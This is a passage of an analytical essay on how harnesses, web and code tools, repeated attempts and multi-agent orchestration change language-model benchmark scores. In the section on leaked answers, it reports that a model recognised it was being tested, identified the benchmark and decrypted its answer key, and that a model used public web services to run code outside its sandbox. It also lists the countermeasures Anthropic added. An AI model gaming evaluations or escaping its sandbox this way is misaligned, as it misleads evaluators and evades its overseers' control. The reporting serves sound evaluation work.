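The gain from a better harness can also be measured as the time users would otherwise wait for a model that does as well without it. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made forecasts that allow this comparison. They tested 17 models in a simple harness with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, and collected the best published scores from more elaborate harnesses. They fitted a straight line relating release dates to ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and an S-shaped curve relating those ratings to benchmark scores. They then extended both to forecast benchmark scores separately for simple harnesses and for the best ones.

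Their starting gap was about 29 points. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. That gain from software outside the model is far larger than METR's 8 points, but METR had kept its tasks away from the people building its agents. The harnesses at the top of the SWE-bench leaderboard often had instructions written for that benchmark and used more computation on each task.

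SWE-bench's maintainers have since run newer models in their own minimal harness. According to SWE-bench, it has only a command line, so it is even simpler than the one Pimpale and colleagues used. Willison (2026) reported the results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) has later scores from the same harness, and There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* collects the scores developers report for their own models.

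| Forecast for SWE-bench Verified | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Simple harness, January 2026: 54% | 76.8% in February 2026 (Willison) |
| Best harness, January 2026: 87% | 80.9% reported in November 2025 and 87.6% in April 2026 (There's An AI For That) |
| Simple harness reaches 90%: January 2028 | 97.0% by 1 September 2026 (Vals AI) |
| Best harness reaches 90%: around March 2026 | By 1 September 2026 at the latest (Vals AI) |

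Pimpale and colleagues slightly overestimated how well the best harnesses would score and greatly underestimated simple ones. They expected a gap of 33 points between the two at the start of 2026. The actual gap was 4 points, between Claude Opus 4.5's scores of 76.8% and 80.9%. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists the same model at 78.2%, 77.8% and 79.0% in three different harnesses. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that a simple harness would take 22 months longer than the best one to reach 90%, but a minimal harness passed 90% at least 16 months earlier than they predicted.

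Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this could happen, because nearly all their data came from models that predate reasoning training. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that it happened because developers now train models to plan, recover from failed steps and decide when to stop, which harnesses used to handle. The scores fit this hypothesis, but the tasks come from public software projects, so newer models may have seen some of the repairs during training.

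The gap has not closed everywhere. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that scores from two harnesses differ by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 but 25 for GPT-5. Training may also be unable to absorb some of what a harness does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes training small models on nested brackets and on Sokoban, a puzzle game, to reproduce what a harness achieved by calling a model repeatedly. Even with more data and longer training, the small models did not match the harness. On modular arithmetic, however, a model that had learned to write out longer reasoning overtook a model with shorter reasoning and a verifier to guide its search.

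## How much do web search and code execution add to what a model can do?

Training can take over some of the work of a harness, but it cannot teach a model what happened after its training data ends or what is in a spreadsheet it has never seen. Search engines and code interpreters (programs that run the code a model writes) can supply that information. Better models therefore still gain from these tools, even where a more sophisticated control loop no longer helps, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the task, as it did for Toolformer.

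### What a research agent does

Suppose somebody asks a research agent when a town's bridge reopened after repairs. The model searches for the bridge's name, and the harness returns a list of titles, addresses and extracts. The model opens the council's page, which gives a planned date in March. Repairs often run late, so the model revises its query and finds a newspaper report of an opening in May. It then looks for a second source, finds a bus company's notice that confirms the date, and cites both pages in its answer.

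A bare model can draw only on its weights. They contain nothing from after its training cutoff, which is June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. They also store facts that were rare in the training data imprecisely, so the model may give a plausible but wrong date for the bridge. Search puts the exact wording of a page into the context. The model can search again if its first query was poor and check a second source in case the first is wrong, and citations let the reader check the result.

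A code interpreter helps with other weaknesses, such as arithmetic. A model that writes out a long multiplication one token at a time can easily get a digit wrong, whereas a program calculates it exactly.

Code also lets a model analyse data too large for its context window. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with nearly half a million numbers from catalyst experiments. At three tokens a number, these would overflow a context window of a million tokens. An agent can instead write a program that reads the files and prints only the few results it needs.

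The third use is testing a conjecture. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, so a model that tried a few cases might conclude that it always does. A two-line program shows that the formula fails at *n* = 40, where it gives 41 × 41. If the program had found no exception, the model would still have needed a proof.

### Humanity's Last Exam and two narrower tests

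Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. The questions are meant to be difficult even for specialists and not answerable with a quick web search. Developers often report one score for the model alone and another for the model with tools. In Anthropic's tests, the tools let the model search the web, open pages and run code.

The table gives paired scores for three models from 2026, newest first. The DeepSeek scores come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which takes them from DeepSeek's own report. The Claude Opus 4.8 scores come from All Things How, and the Claude Mythos Preview scores come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Anthropic's report.

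| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of questions missed without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |

Giving Opus 4.8 tools raised its score slightly more than moving to Mythos Preview, which added 7 points. That is a substantial gain from ordinary software, but Opus 4.8 still missed most of the questions it had missed without tools.

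DeepSeek's model gained twice as much and overtook Opus 4.8, which had led it by 7 points without tools. I would be cautious about this comparison because each developer tested its own model and DeepSeek did not describe its tools in detail, so the difference may come from the set-up. Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens on a question when it had tools, so some of its gain may come from working for longer.

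Humanity's Last Exam can't show how much of the gain comes from search and how much from code. Chartography, a test of 100 tasks on specialised charts such as contour maps and wind roses, comes closer to isolating the effect of code. Anthropic's version gave the model two tools, one for running code on the image and one for cropping it.

| Model | Chartography without tools | Chartography with tools |
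|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |

These are the largest gains in this section. The tools also nearly removed the differences between models, cutting Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 from 13 points to 3. Reading a value off a chart is mostly measurement, and a program can measure just as precisely for a weaker model.

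Tools made little difference on ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without them and 93.9% with them. The model attempted each problem four times, failing 17 of 196 attempts without tools and 12 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Access to the web and training to browse

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but very hard to find. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers confirmed that ChatGPT could not answer them, with or without browsing. An early version of deep research, OpenAI's research agent, could not answer them either. The finished version, which OpenAI had trained to browse, scored between about 10% and 51.5%, depending on how much computation it used.

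ChatGPT with browsing failed partly because the writers had chosen questions it couldn't answer. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that web access adds little to a model that hasn't learned to use it.

*BrowseMaster* (2025) attributes more of the gain to the harness. It describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly to reason, in a harness where one copy plans the search and another writes programs to carry it out. On a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, which ask for obscure facts, the model scored close to zero alone and about 30% with the harness. That is more than half the best score of deep research, an agent trained for the task, which is good evidence that the general reasoning model had latent ability.

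An older model had less untapped ability for tools to bring out. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026) tests models on questions that combine text and images, on which people with a browser score 68%. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 2.7% in one set-up and 11.4% in another, apparently without and with browsing tools. The much newer GPT-5.2 rose from 6.0% to 36.0% with the same change.

This is close to the test that came out of the LessWrong dispute, which compared an old model in a new harness with a new model. The old model with tools beat the new one without them, so the harness unlocked some untapped capability. But GPT-4o gained 9 points from the tools and GPT-5.2 gained 30, so most of what GPT-5.2 could do with a browser was beyond GPT-4o. Chartography showed the opposite pattern. A browser fetches pages, but the model still has to choose what to look for next and identify unreliable pages, and better models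 do this better.

Search can still help more than a newer model when a question depends on a particular fact. On the academic questions in *ScholarSearch* (2025), GPT-4o scored 3.6% and its search version scored 18.8%. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the scores were 2.2% and 10.3%. GPT-4.1, a newer model without search, scored 7.2%. However, the search versions are separate models that OpenAI trained for searching, so the gains come from both the tool and the training.

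Developers have since built much of this ability into their products. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 90.1% on BrowseComp, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026). Search is therefore no longer part of the elicitation gap for most people, though it is still part of the adoption gap for the business users who, by OpenAI's count, have never tried it.

### Starace's test of three harnesses on GAIA

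GAIA is a benchmark of 466 general research tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three harnesses on it. Starace published his predictions before collecting the data, and gave five models 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each.

The first harness was the plain agent loop described earlier, with a web browser. In the second, one role plans, another acts and another rates the result, and they repeat this until the rater accepts the result. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without any tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. All three harnesses could run code, but the second and third also had a text editor, and had a search tool instead of the browser.

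The table gives the scores on the harder questions, leaving out runs that a technical fault at Anthropic had spoiled.

| Model | Plain loop, with browser | Planner, actor and rater, with search | Plan first, then act, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
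| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The largest difference is for Opus 4.7, which scored 28 points higher in the harness with three roles than in the plain loop. That figure leaves out the 43 of its 258 runs in the better harness that the fault ended. If those runs count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. Starace prefers the larger figure because the fault had nothing to do with the harness design. But the fault tended to occur after the harness had removed older material from a full context, so it probably hit long runs on difficult questions more often. If so, leaving those runs out overstates the harness's benefit, and the real gap is between 14 and 28 points.

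The different web tools matter even more. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with the plain loop reflects both the design and the tools, and that only the other two harnesses can be compared on design alone. Their designs are quite different, but Opus scores almost the same in both, and so does Sonnet. Both models do far worse in the plain loop, which suggests that most of their gain came from the search tool rather than from dividing the work into roles.

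Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. He concludes that the results contradict this, since Opus has the largest gap. In the clean comparison, however, the difference is 26 points for Haiku, about 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, as he predicted. The other companies' models fit his prediction less well. Gemini did 11 points better when it planned first, and GPT-5.5 did 4 points better.

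On the harder questions, the harness that planned first averaged 6 tool calls per attempt, against 22 for the plain loop, so the better harnesses were not simply doing more work. Gemini in that harness had the highest score and the lowest cost per correct answer, at $0.23. Starace got all these results with the models' reasoning switched off to save money, and the gaps may well be smaller with it on.

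### Scientific data analysis without the web

SciWorkBench tests agents that can run code but have no internet access. Its 98 tasks come from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The best two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Opus 5 in Claude Code, both scored about 57 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 0.07 points is too small to be meaningful. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex also graded the answers, without being shown which model had produced each one.

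Zhang and colleagues ran four other models in both harnesses. The table shows each model's score in Claude Code minus its score in Codex, in points, so a negative number means the model did better in Codex.

| Model | All tasks | Biology | Chemistry and materials | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +14.1 | +9.2 | +19.8 | +14.9 |
| Kimi K3 | +6.6 | +4.6 | +9.5 | +5.4 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | −5.6 | −5.1 | −10.6 | +5.0 |
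| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −15.5 | −15.3 | −15.0 | −18.1 |

The average difference between the two harnesses across the four models is almost exactly zero, but some models score about 15 points lower with the harness that suits them less. For Seed2.1 Pro, the better harness depends on the field, although that reversal could be chance because there were few repeat runs. These differences may arise because each model has trained with tools more like those of one harness than the other, but nobody tested this here.

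The result supports the claim that a particular harness can fail to bring out an ability the model has. But it counts against the third premise of the argument for untapped capability, that the gains are general. A firm that chose Claude Code because it suited GLM-5.3-Flash would lose slightly more than it had gained if it switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Leaked answers, citations and discovery

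An agent with a search engine can sometimes find a benchmark's answers instead of working them out. Samsen Knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* reports that Opus 4.6 came across leaked answers in public sources on 9 of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions. On two more, it inferred that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. The rate of such unintended solutions was 0.24% with a single agent and 0.87% with several agents working together, which used more tokens and so had more chances to find a leak.

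The known effect on Humanity's Last Exam is also small. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) lowered Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% because an improved detector had found three more cases of cheating. Leaks on this scale could not explain gains of 8 points. However, these are only the cases that Anthropic caught, and they don't show how large the effect is for developers that check less carefully.

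For Fable 5.1, Anthropic used three countermeasures on Humanity's Last Exam:

- A blocklist kept the agent away from more than 70 sites and pages, including web archives, homework sites and the exam's own paper in *Nature*.
- Another model, Claude Opus 5, read every transcript and flagged any in which the agent seemed to have found an answer in a source about the exam. Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong.
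- The agent could open only web addresses that had already appeared in its search results or on pages it had visited. Anthropic added this rule after finding that a model could use public web services to run its own code outside the sandbox.

GAIA scores are more at risk of being inflated, because the answers to the questions Starace used are public. He considers whether the models had memorised the answers, but an agent with a search tool might also look them up during the test.

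Blocklists do not remove the research paper that a question is based on. If a chemist wrote a question from her own published work, an agent that finds the paper has done legitimate research but has not shown that it could solve the problem without the paper. Finding the answer and working it out count equally in the scores with tools.

Even when a report cites a page, the page may not support the claim attached to it. DRACO, a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, grades reports on 100 research requests for citation quality, accuracy, breadth and presentation, and combines these into one score. Changing the grading model can move that score by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of the agents stays the same. DRACO can therefore show which agent writes better reports, but its overall score does not show how often citations are wrong.

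Even a perfect score on BrowseComp would only show that a model can find things somebody already knows. A new result has no answer key, so a researcher has to judge whether it is right. SciWorkBench comes closer to testing this judgment, since agents have to choose a method and decide which conclusions the data support. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often checked whether their code had run and produced the right files, but not whether the result made scientific sense. A code interpreter doesn't help with that kind of mistake, because a program that applies the wrong method runs without an error message.

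## How much do repeated attempts, checking and orchestration add?

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so it may get a question right on the fifth attempt after four failures. A harness can therefore run the model several times, check the answers, and keep the best one or send it back for improvement. Orchestration means dividing work among several model calls or agents and combining the results. On hard tests, systems built this way have scored 20 points or more above the same models used alone. But they usually cost far more to run, and newer models have tended to match their scores within months.

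### What ten attempts are worth

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.2 and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Repeated attempts help the user only if something picks out the right answer. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts the 20 right answers and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 71% of accepted answers are right. With ten attempts, there is a 4% chance that it accepts none, so picking at random among the accepted answers succeeds about 69% of the time. More attempts hardly help, because they can't raise this above 71%.

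On harder problems the verifier matters even more. If *p* is only 0.02, a hundred attempts will include at least one right answer 87% of the time. But the same verifier will accept about two right answers and ten wrong ones, and a random pick among them will be right only 17% of the time. A perfect verifier would succeed 87% of the time.

In practice, attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the model averages 20% because it solves half the problems 40% of the time and never solves the other half. Ten attempts then include a right answer 50% of the time instead of 89%, and success with the imperfect verifier falls from 69% to 43%. The verifier can repeat its mistakes too, and if it runs on the same model, it may make the same error that produced the wrong answer.

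### Land's 29 attempts at a puzzle

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Two guesses are allowed. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts start from a text version of the grids, some from a picture, and some produce a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and each nominates two answers.

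In February 2026 the system officially scored 72.9%, at $38.99 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 on its own, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle. The system scored 20 percentage points higher but cost about 20 times as much. Failed calls to OpenAI's service probably raised the system's cost, which was $19.69 a puzzle on the public puzzles.

In Land's logs from the public puzzles, at least one attempt was right on 144 of the 167 test grids (86%), and the system solved 128 (77%). Submitting the two most common answers would have solved about 120, so the elaborate judging added only about eight.

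The logs also show many attempts making the same mistake. On one puzzle, 12 attempts gave the same wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. The judges solved the puzzle by choosing the right answer as one of their two guesses. On another puzzle, the examples showed water flowing downwards, and the test grid added walls. Most attempts ignored the walls, and the judges discarded the few that had handled them correctly.

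Land submitted the system in December 2025. By the time he wrote it up, newer single models had come closer to its score at a fraction of the cost. He expects the same design to score higher when built on stronger models, but he also expects its lead over the best of those models to shrink.

### Google's mathematics systems

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system for research mathematicians. A coordinating agent splits a project into parallel lines of work, and other agents search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. A report counts as finished only when every reviewer agent has approved it. The system uses standard Gemini models without special training.

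Epoch AI tested the system on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. The developers could not see the problems or watch the system work on them. It solved 23 of 48, or 48%, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The 29 points cannot all be attributed to orchestration. Epoch AI's usual harness limits the number of tokens, but the co-mathematician's only limit was 48 hours per problem. Its agents could also call Gemini Deep Think, a Google system that spends more computation on reasoning. The score therefore reflects coordination, tools, extra computation and a second system, and the published test does not separate their effects. Zheng and colleagues give no price but say an attempt makes about as many model and tool calls as a long AI-assisted programming session.

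In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. This is OpenAI's own figure and the comparison is rough, but the system had clearly lost its lead within four months.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, improves programs through repeated attempts. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the search continues from the better ones. It has helped researchers find new algorithms, which stay useful even after a better model comes out. But it only works on problems whose solutions a program can score. The mathematician Gergely Bérczi tried it on conjectures about a family of coefficients. It failed on the harder cases, but its results hinted at a useful formula. He gave that hint to the co-mathematician, which produced proofs of two of the conjectures. Mathematicians were still checking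 the proofs when Zheng and colleagues published.

The 10% error rate in the earlier calculation leaves out another way the co-mathematician's reviewers can fail. When an agent cannot repair a flawed argument, repeated rewriting sometimes hides the flaw from the reviewers, though Zheng and colleagues call this rare. At other times the agents never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round.

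A person can make use of work that reviewer agents reject. The mathematician Marc Lackenby read a proof that a reviewer agent had marked as wrong, saw that its strategy was clever and realised he could fill the gap. He and the system then settled an open question in group theory. Lackenby said the system works best when the user knows the field, so part of the gain came from his expertise.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

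A harness can also improve a score without extra attempts, by changing what information the model retains. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people, not just on the share of games solved. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives the model's results in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

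| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best from each harness. When both use the same reasoning effort, the gap between them ranges from 36 points to more than 80, and the adapter is always cheaper.

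OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the problem in July, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens.

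This is very good evidence that a harness can make a model look less capable than it is, but much weaker evidence that users are missing out, because ChatGPT and Codex already have both settings turned on. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning in the context, so the adapter mostly restores their training conditions. Developers who build their own harnesses without these settings could benefit from adding them.

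The new model also made a large difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, 55 points more than Sol. That is also well above the 38.3% that Sol reached with better settings five weeks earlier, though on a different set of games. But when ARC Prize published its results, no model had reached 99.9% in the standard harness.

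### Do benchmarks miss 82% of performance?

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) claims in its subtitle that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The researchers ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks. They then calculated how well an ideal selector would do if it either chose the best model for each question in advance or used a perfect judge to choose among finished answers.

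| Method | Average accuracy | Average cost per question | Average reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | $0.17 | – |
| Best model for each question, chosen in advance | 88.8% | $0.08 | 54% |
| Every model once, with a perfect judge | 91.7% | $0.93 | 66% |
| Every model ten times, with a perfect judge | 95.2% | $9.34 | 82% |

The 82% figure is a reduction in errors. Average accuracy rises by only 13 points, at 55 times the cost, although the abstract describes the comparison as matched in cost. That description does fit choosing a model in advance, which costs less than using the best single model.

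The 82% figure is generous even as a measure of the reduction in errors. Fowler and colleagues average the percentage reductions from the 16 benchmarks, so fixing the last 2.6% of answers on an easy Python test counts as a 100% reduction. Using the average accuracies in the table instead gives a reduction of 73%, and lowers the figure for choosing in advance from 54% to 36%.

Some of the gain also comes from guessing. GPQA Diamond is a science test with four options per question, so 21 random guesses would include the right option 99.8% of the time. The perfect score that 21 models get when a perfect judge picks from their answers is therefore no evidence of hidden ability.

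The 82% is better understood as an upper limit, because nobody could make these selections perfectly in practice. Choosing in advance requires knowing each model's chance of success on each question, which real routing software can only estimate, and choosing afterwards requires a judge that already knows which answers are right. Fowler and colleagues say that their frontier is not a deployment strategy, but they call the same gains "achievable today" in their introduction.

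Programming comes closest to having such a judge, because a user can write tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs, the best model solved 40.8%. Choosing the ideal model for each job would raise this to 49.0%, and running every model ten times with a perfect judge would raise it to 74.2%. That last gain would be very valuable on some jobs, but it would raise the cost from $2.61 to $123 a job and require the user's tests to be as good as the benchmark's own.

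### When several agents do worse than one

Dividing a job among agents can also lower the score. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, keeping the tools, instructions and total computation the same. The best result was an 81% gain on financial analysis, by a team whose central agent handed out separate pieces of work and checked them. The worst was a 70% loss on a planning task where each step depends on the last. These are relative changes, so a single-agent score of 30% would rise to 54% in the best case and fall to 9% in the worst.

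When a team of agents splits a fixed token budget, each agent has fewer tokens and gets short messages from the others instead of the full history that a single agent would have in its context. These limits matter most on jobs with many tools or many dependent steps. By the researchers' measure, errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in teams of independent agents, but by 4.4 in teams where a central agent checked the work.

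Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that threshold holds, fewer jobs will benefit from a team of agents as models improve. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the researchers' statistical model explains just 37% of the variation in performance. The model did, however, correctly predict the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews related research that also finds that gains level off or reverse as the number of agents grows.

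These results do not contradict the co-mathematician's score, because Kim and colleagues measured the effect of dividing a fixed amount of computation, while Google's system could use much more.

### Open-ended research

Unlike the co-mathematician's benchmark problems, which had definite answers, the tasks in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had no answer key. They were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what it produced.

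The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the original researchers, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course.

The agents sent their drafts for dozens of rounds of AI review, but no review recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results. Both runs ended with more than half of the model-call budget unspent. In terms of the earlier formula, the verifier worked, but *p* seems to have been close to zero.

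Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the harness is unlikely to be the main reason for them.

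## How much does the harness change the results of coding agents?

Coding is the best place to measure the effect of a harness, because tests grade the work automatically and developers have built dozens of coding harnesses. Leaderboards and several large comparisons show a model's score rising or falling by 10 to 40 percentage points when the harness changes, but experiments that also rerun the same agent unchanged mostly find differences of less than 5 points between popular harnesses.

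### SWE-agent, Agentless and Devin

The case that harnesses have large effects goes back to SWE-agent, a 2024 harness from researchers at Princeton University. They reasoned that a model needs different commands than a programmer does. A programmer can print a 3,000-line file and scroll to the part that matters, but a model gets all 3,000 lines in its context. SWE-agent's file viewer therefore showed about 100 lines at a time, and its search command returned a short list of matches. Its editing command rejected any change that broke the syntax and returned the error, so the model could correct the mistake immediately instead of running into it several steps later.

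Agentless, from the same year, has no agent loop. It follows a fixed sequence in which the model picks out the files that probably contain the bug, narrows them down to particular functions and writes several possible repairs. Agentless then runs tests to choose one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Finding the Right Fit* that this pipeline still reached competitive results on software repair. The pipeline's designers built their knowledge of how people track down bugs into the program, so the model did not have to plan.

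The most famous early result is from Devin, a coding agent that the start-up Cognition announced in March 2024. Devin solved about 14% of the SWE-bench tasks, while earlier systems working without help had solved about 2%. But Cognition compared Devin with other groups' systems and did not run the same model in two harnesses, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the harness.

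### One model, different harnesses

Later comparisons do keep the model fixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published examples, including those in the table. The last two rows originally come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents on the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Lower-scoring harness | Higher-scoring harness | Gap in points |
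|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard leaderboard harness, 45.9% | Claude Code, 55.4% | 9.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent, 58.6% | xAI's own, 72–75% | 13–16 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | Starting version, 69.7% | Automatically improved version, 77.0% | 7.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General-purpose harness, 34% | SWE-agent, 68% | 34 |
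| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 | General-purpose harness, 12% | SWE-agent, 46% | 34 |

On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness. The choice of harness affected scores about twice as much as the choice among those models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that readers can learn little about a model from its benchmark score unless they know which harness was used.

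Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5 by 22 points in both harnesses, which suggests that the 34-point gaps arose because the general-purpose harness was bad at software repair. A programmer who already uses a coding harness can't expect a similar gain.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models of similar strength in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest harness passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The fullest one summarised old steps, checked the model's work along the way and could go back to an earlier state. Moving from the simplest to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models' scores differed by only 2.5 to 5 points within any one harness.

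The ranking of the models also reversed in six of nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts.

### The 66 configurations

Li and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They tested five models in each of four harnesses that accept any model, plus two models in their own company's harness, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. They ran these 22 combinations on three benchmarks, which made 66 configurations. The table shows the share of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each combination solved.

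| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 35% | 30% | 41% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 52% | 60% | 54% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41% | 43% | 32% | 41% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 17% | 11% | 29% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 10% | 6% | 8% | 10% |

DeepSeek Harness is DeepSeek's own harness, so that score appears twice. Opus 5 beats Astra by 8 points in OpenHands but trails Astra by 30 in Pi. Li and colleagues counted one run per task, and Opus 5's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, so a second run might erase it. The gap between the two models changes by 38 points from one harness to the other, or 24 of the 63 tasks, which is too large to be chance.

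Li and colleagues read matched runs to find out why, and many of the causes were mundane. For example, Pi sets no default time limit on commands, and on two of the benchmarks, 34 runs in Pi stalled waiting for a command that never finished. Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands there, which may partly explain why it does well in Pi.

OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. It stopped 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. In openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing, Kimi did not make this mistake.

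One task shows how a default time limit on commands can decide the outcome. Kimi had to move a text box in an image and wrote a script for GIMP, an image editor. In both harnesses, Pi and openJiuwen, the script lacked the line that closes GIMP, so the program kept waiting for input. After 300 seconds openJiuwen stopped the command and returned a timeout message. Kimi worked out what was wrong, confirmed that the image was correct and finished in 11 minutes. Pi returned nothing, and the run reached its 40-minute limit with no image.

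These cases support the view that simple changes can release ability a model already has, since a time limit is one line of code. They also show that the gain may only undo damage the harness was causing. Some of the damage started outside the harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, errors in the model provider's connection cut off turns in 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in Pi, and Li and colleagues scored those runs as failures. They argue that a good harness should handle such errors, but a user with a reliable connection would see a smaller gap.

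### Large gaps that survive repetition

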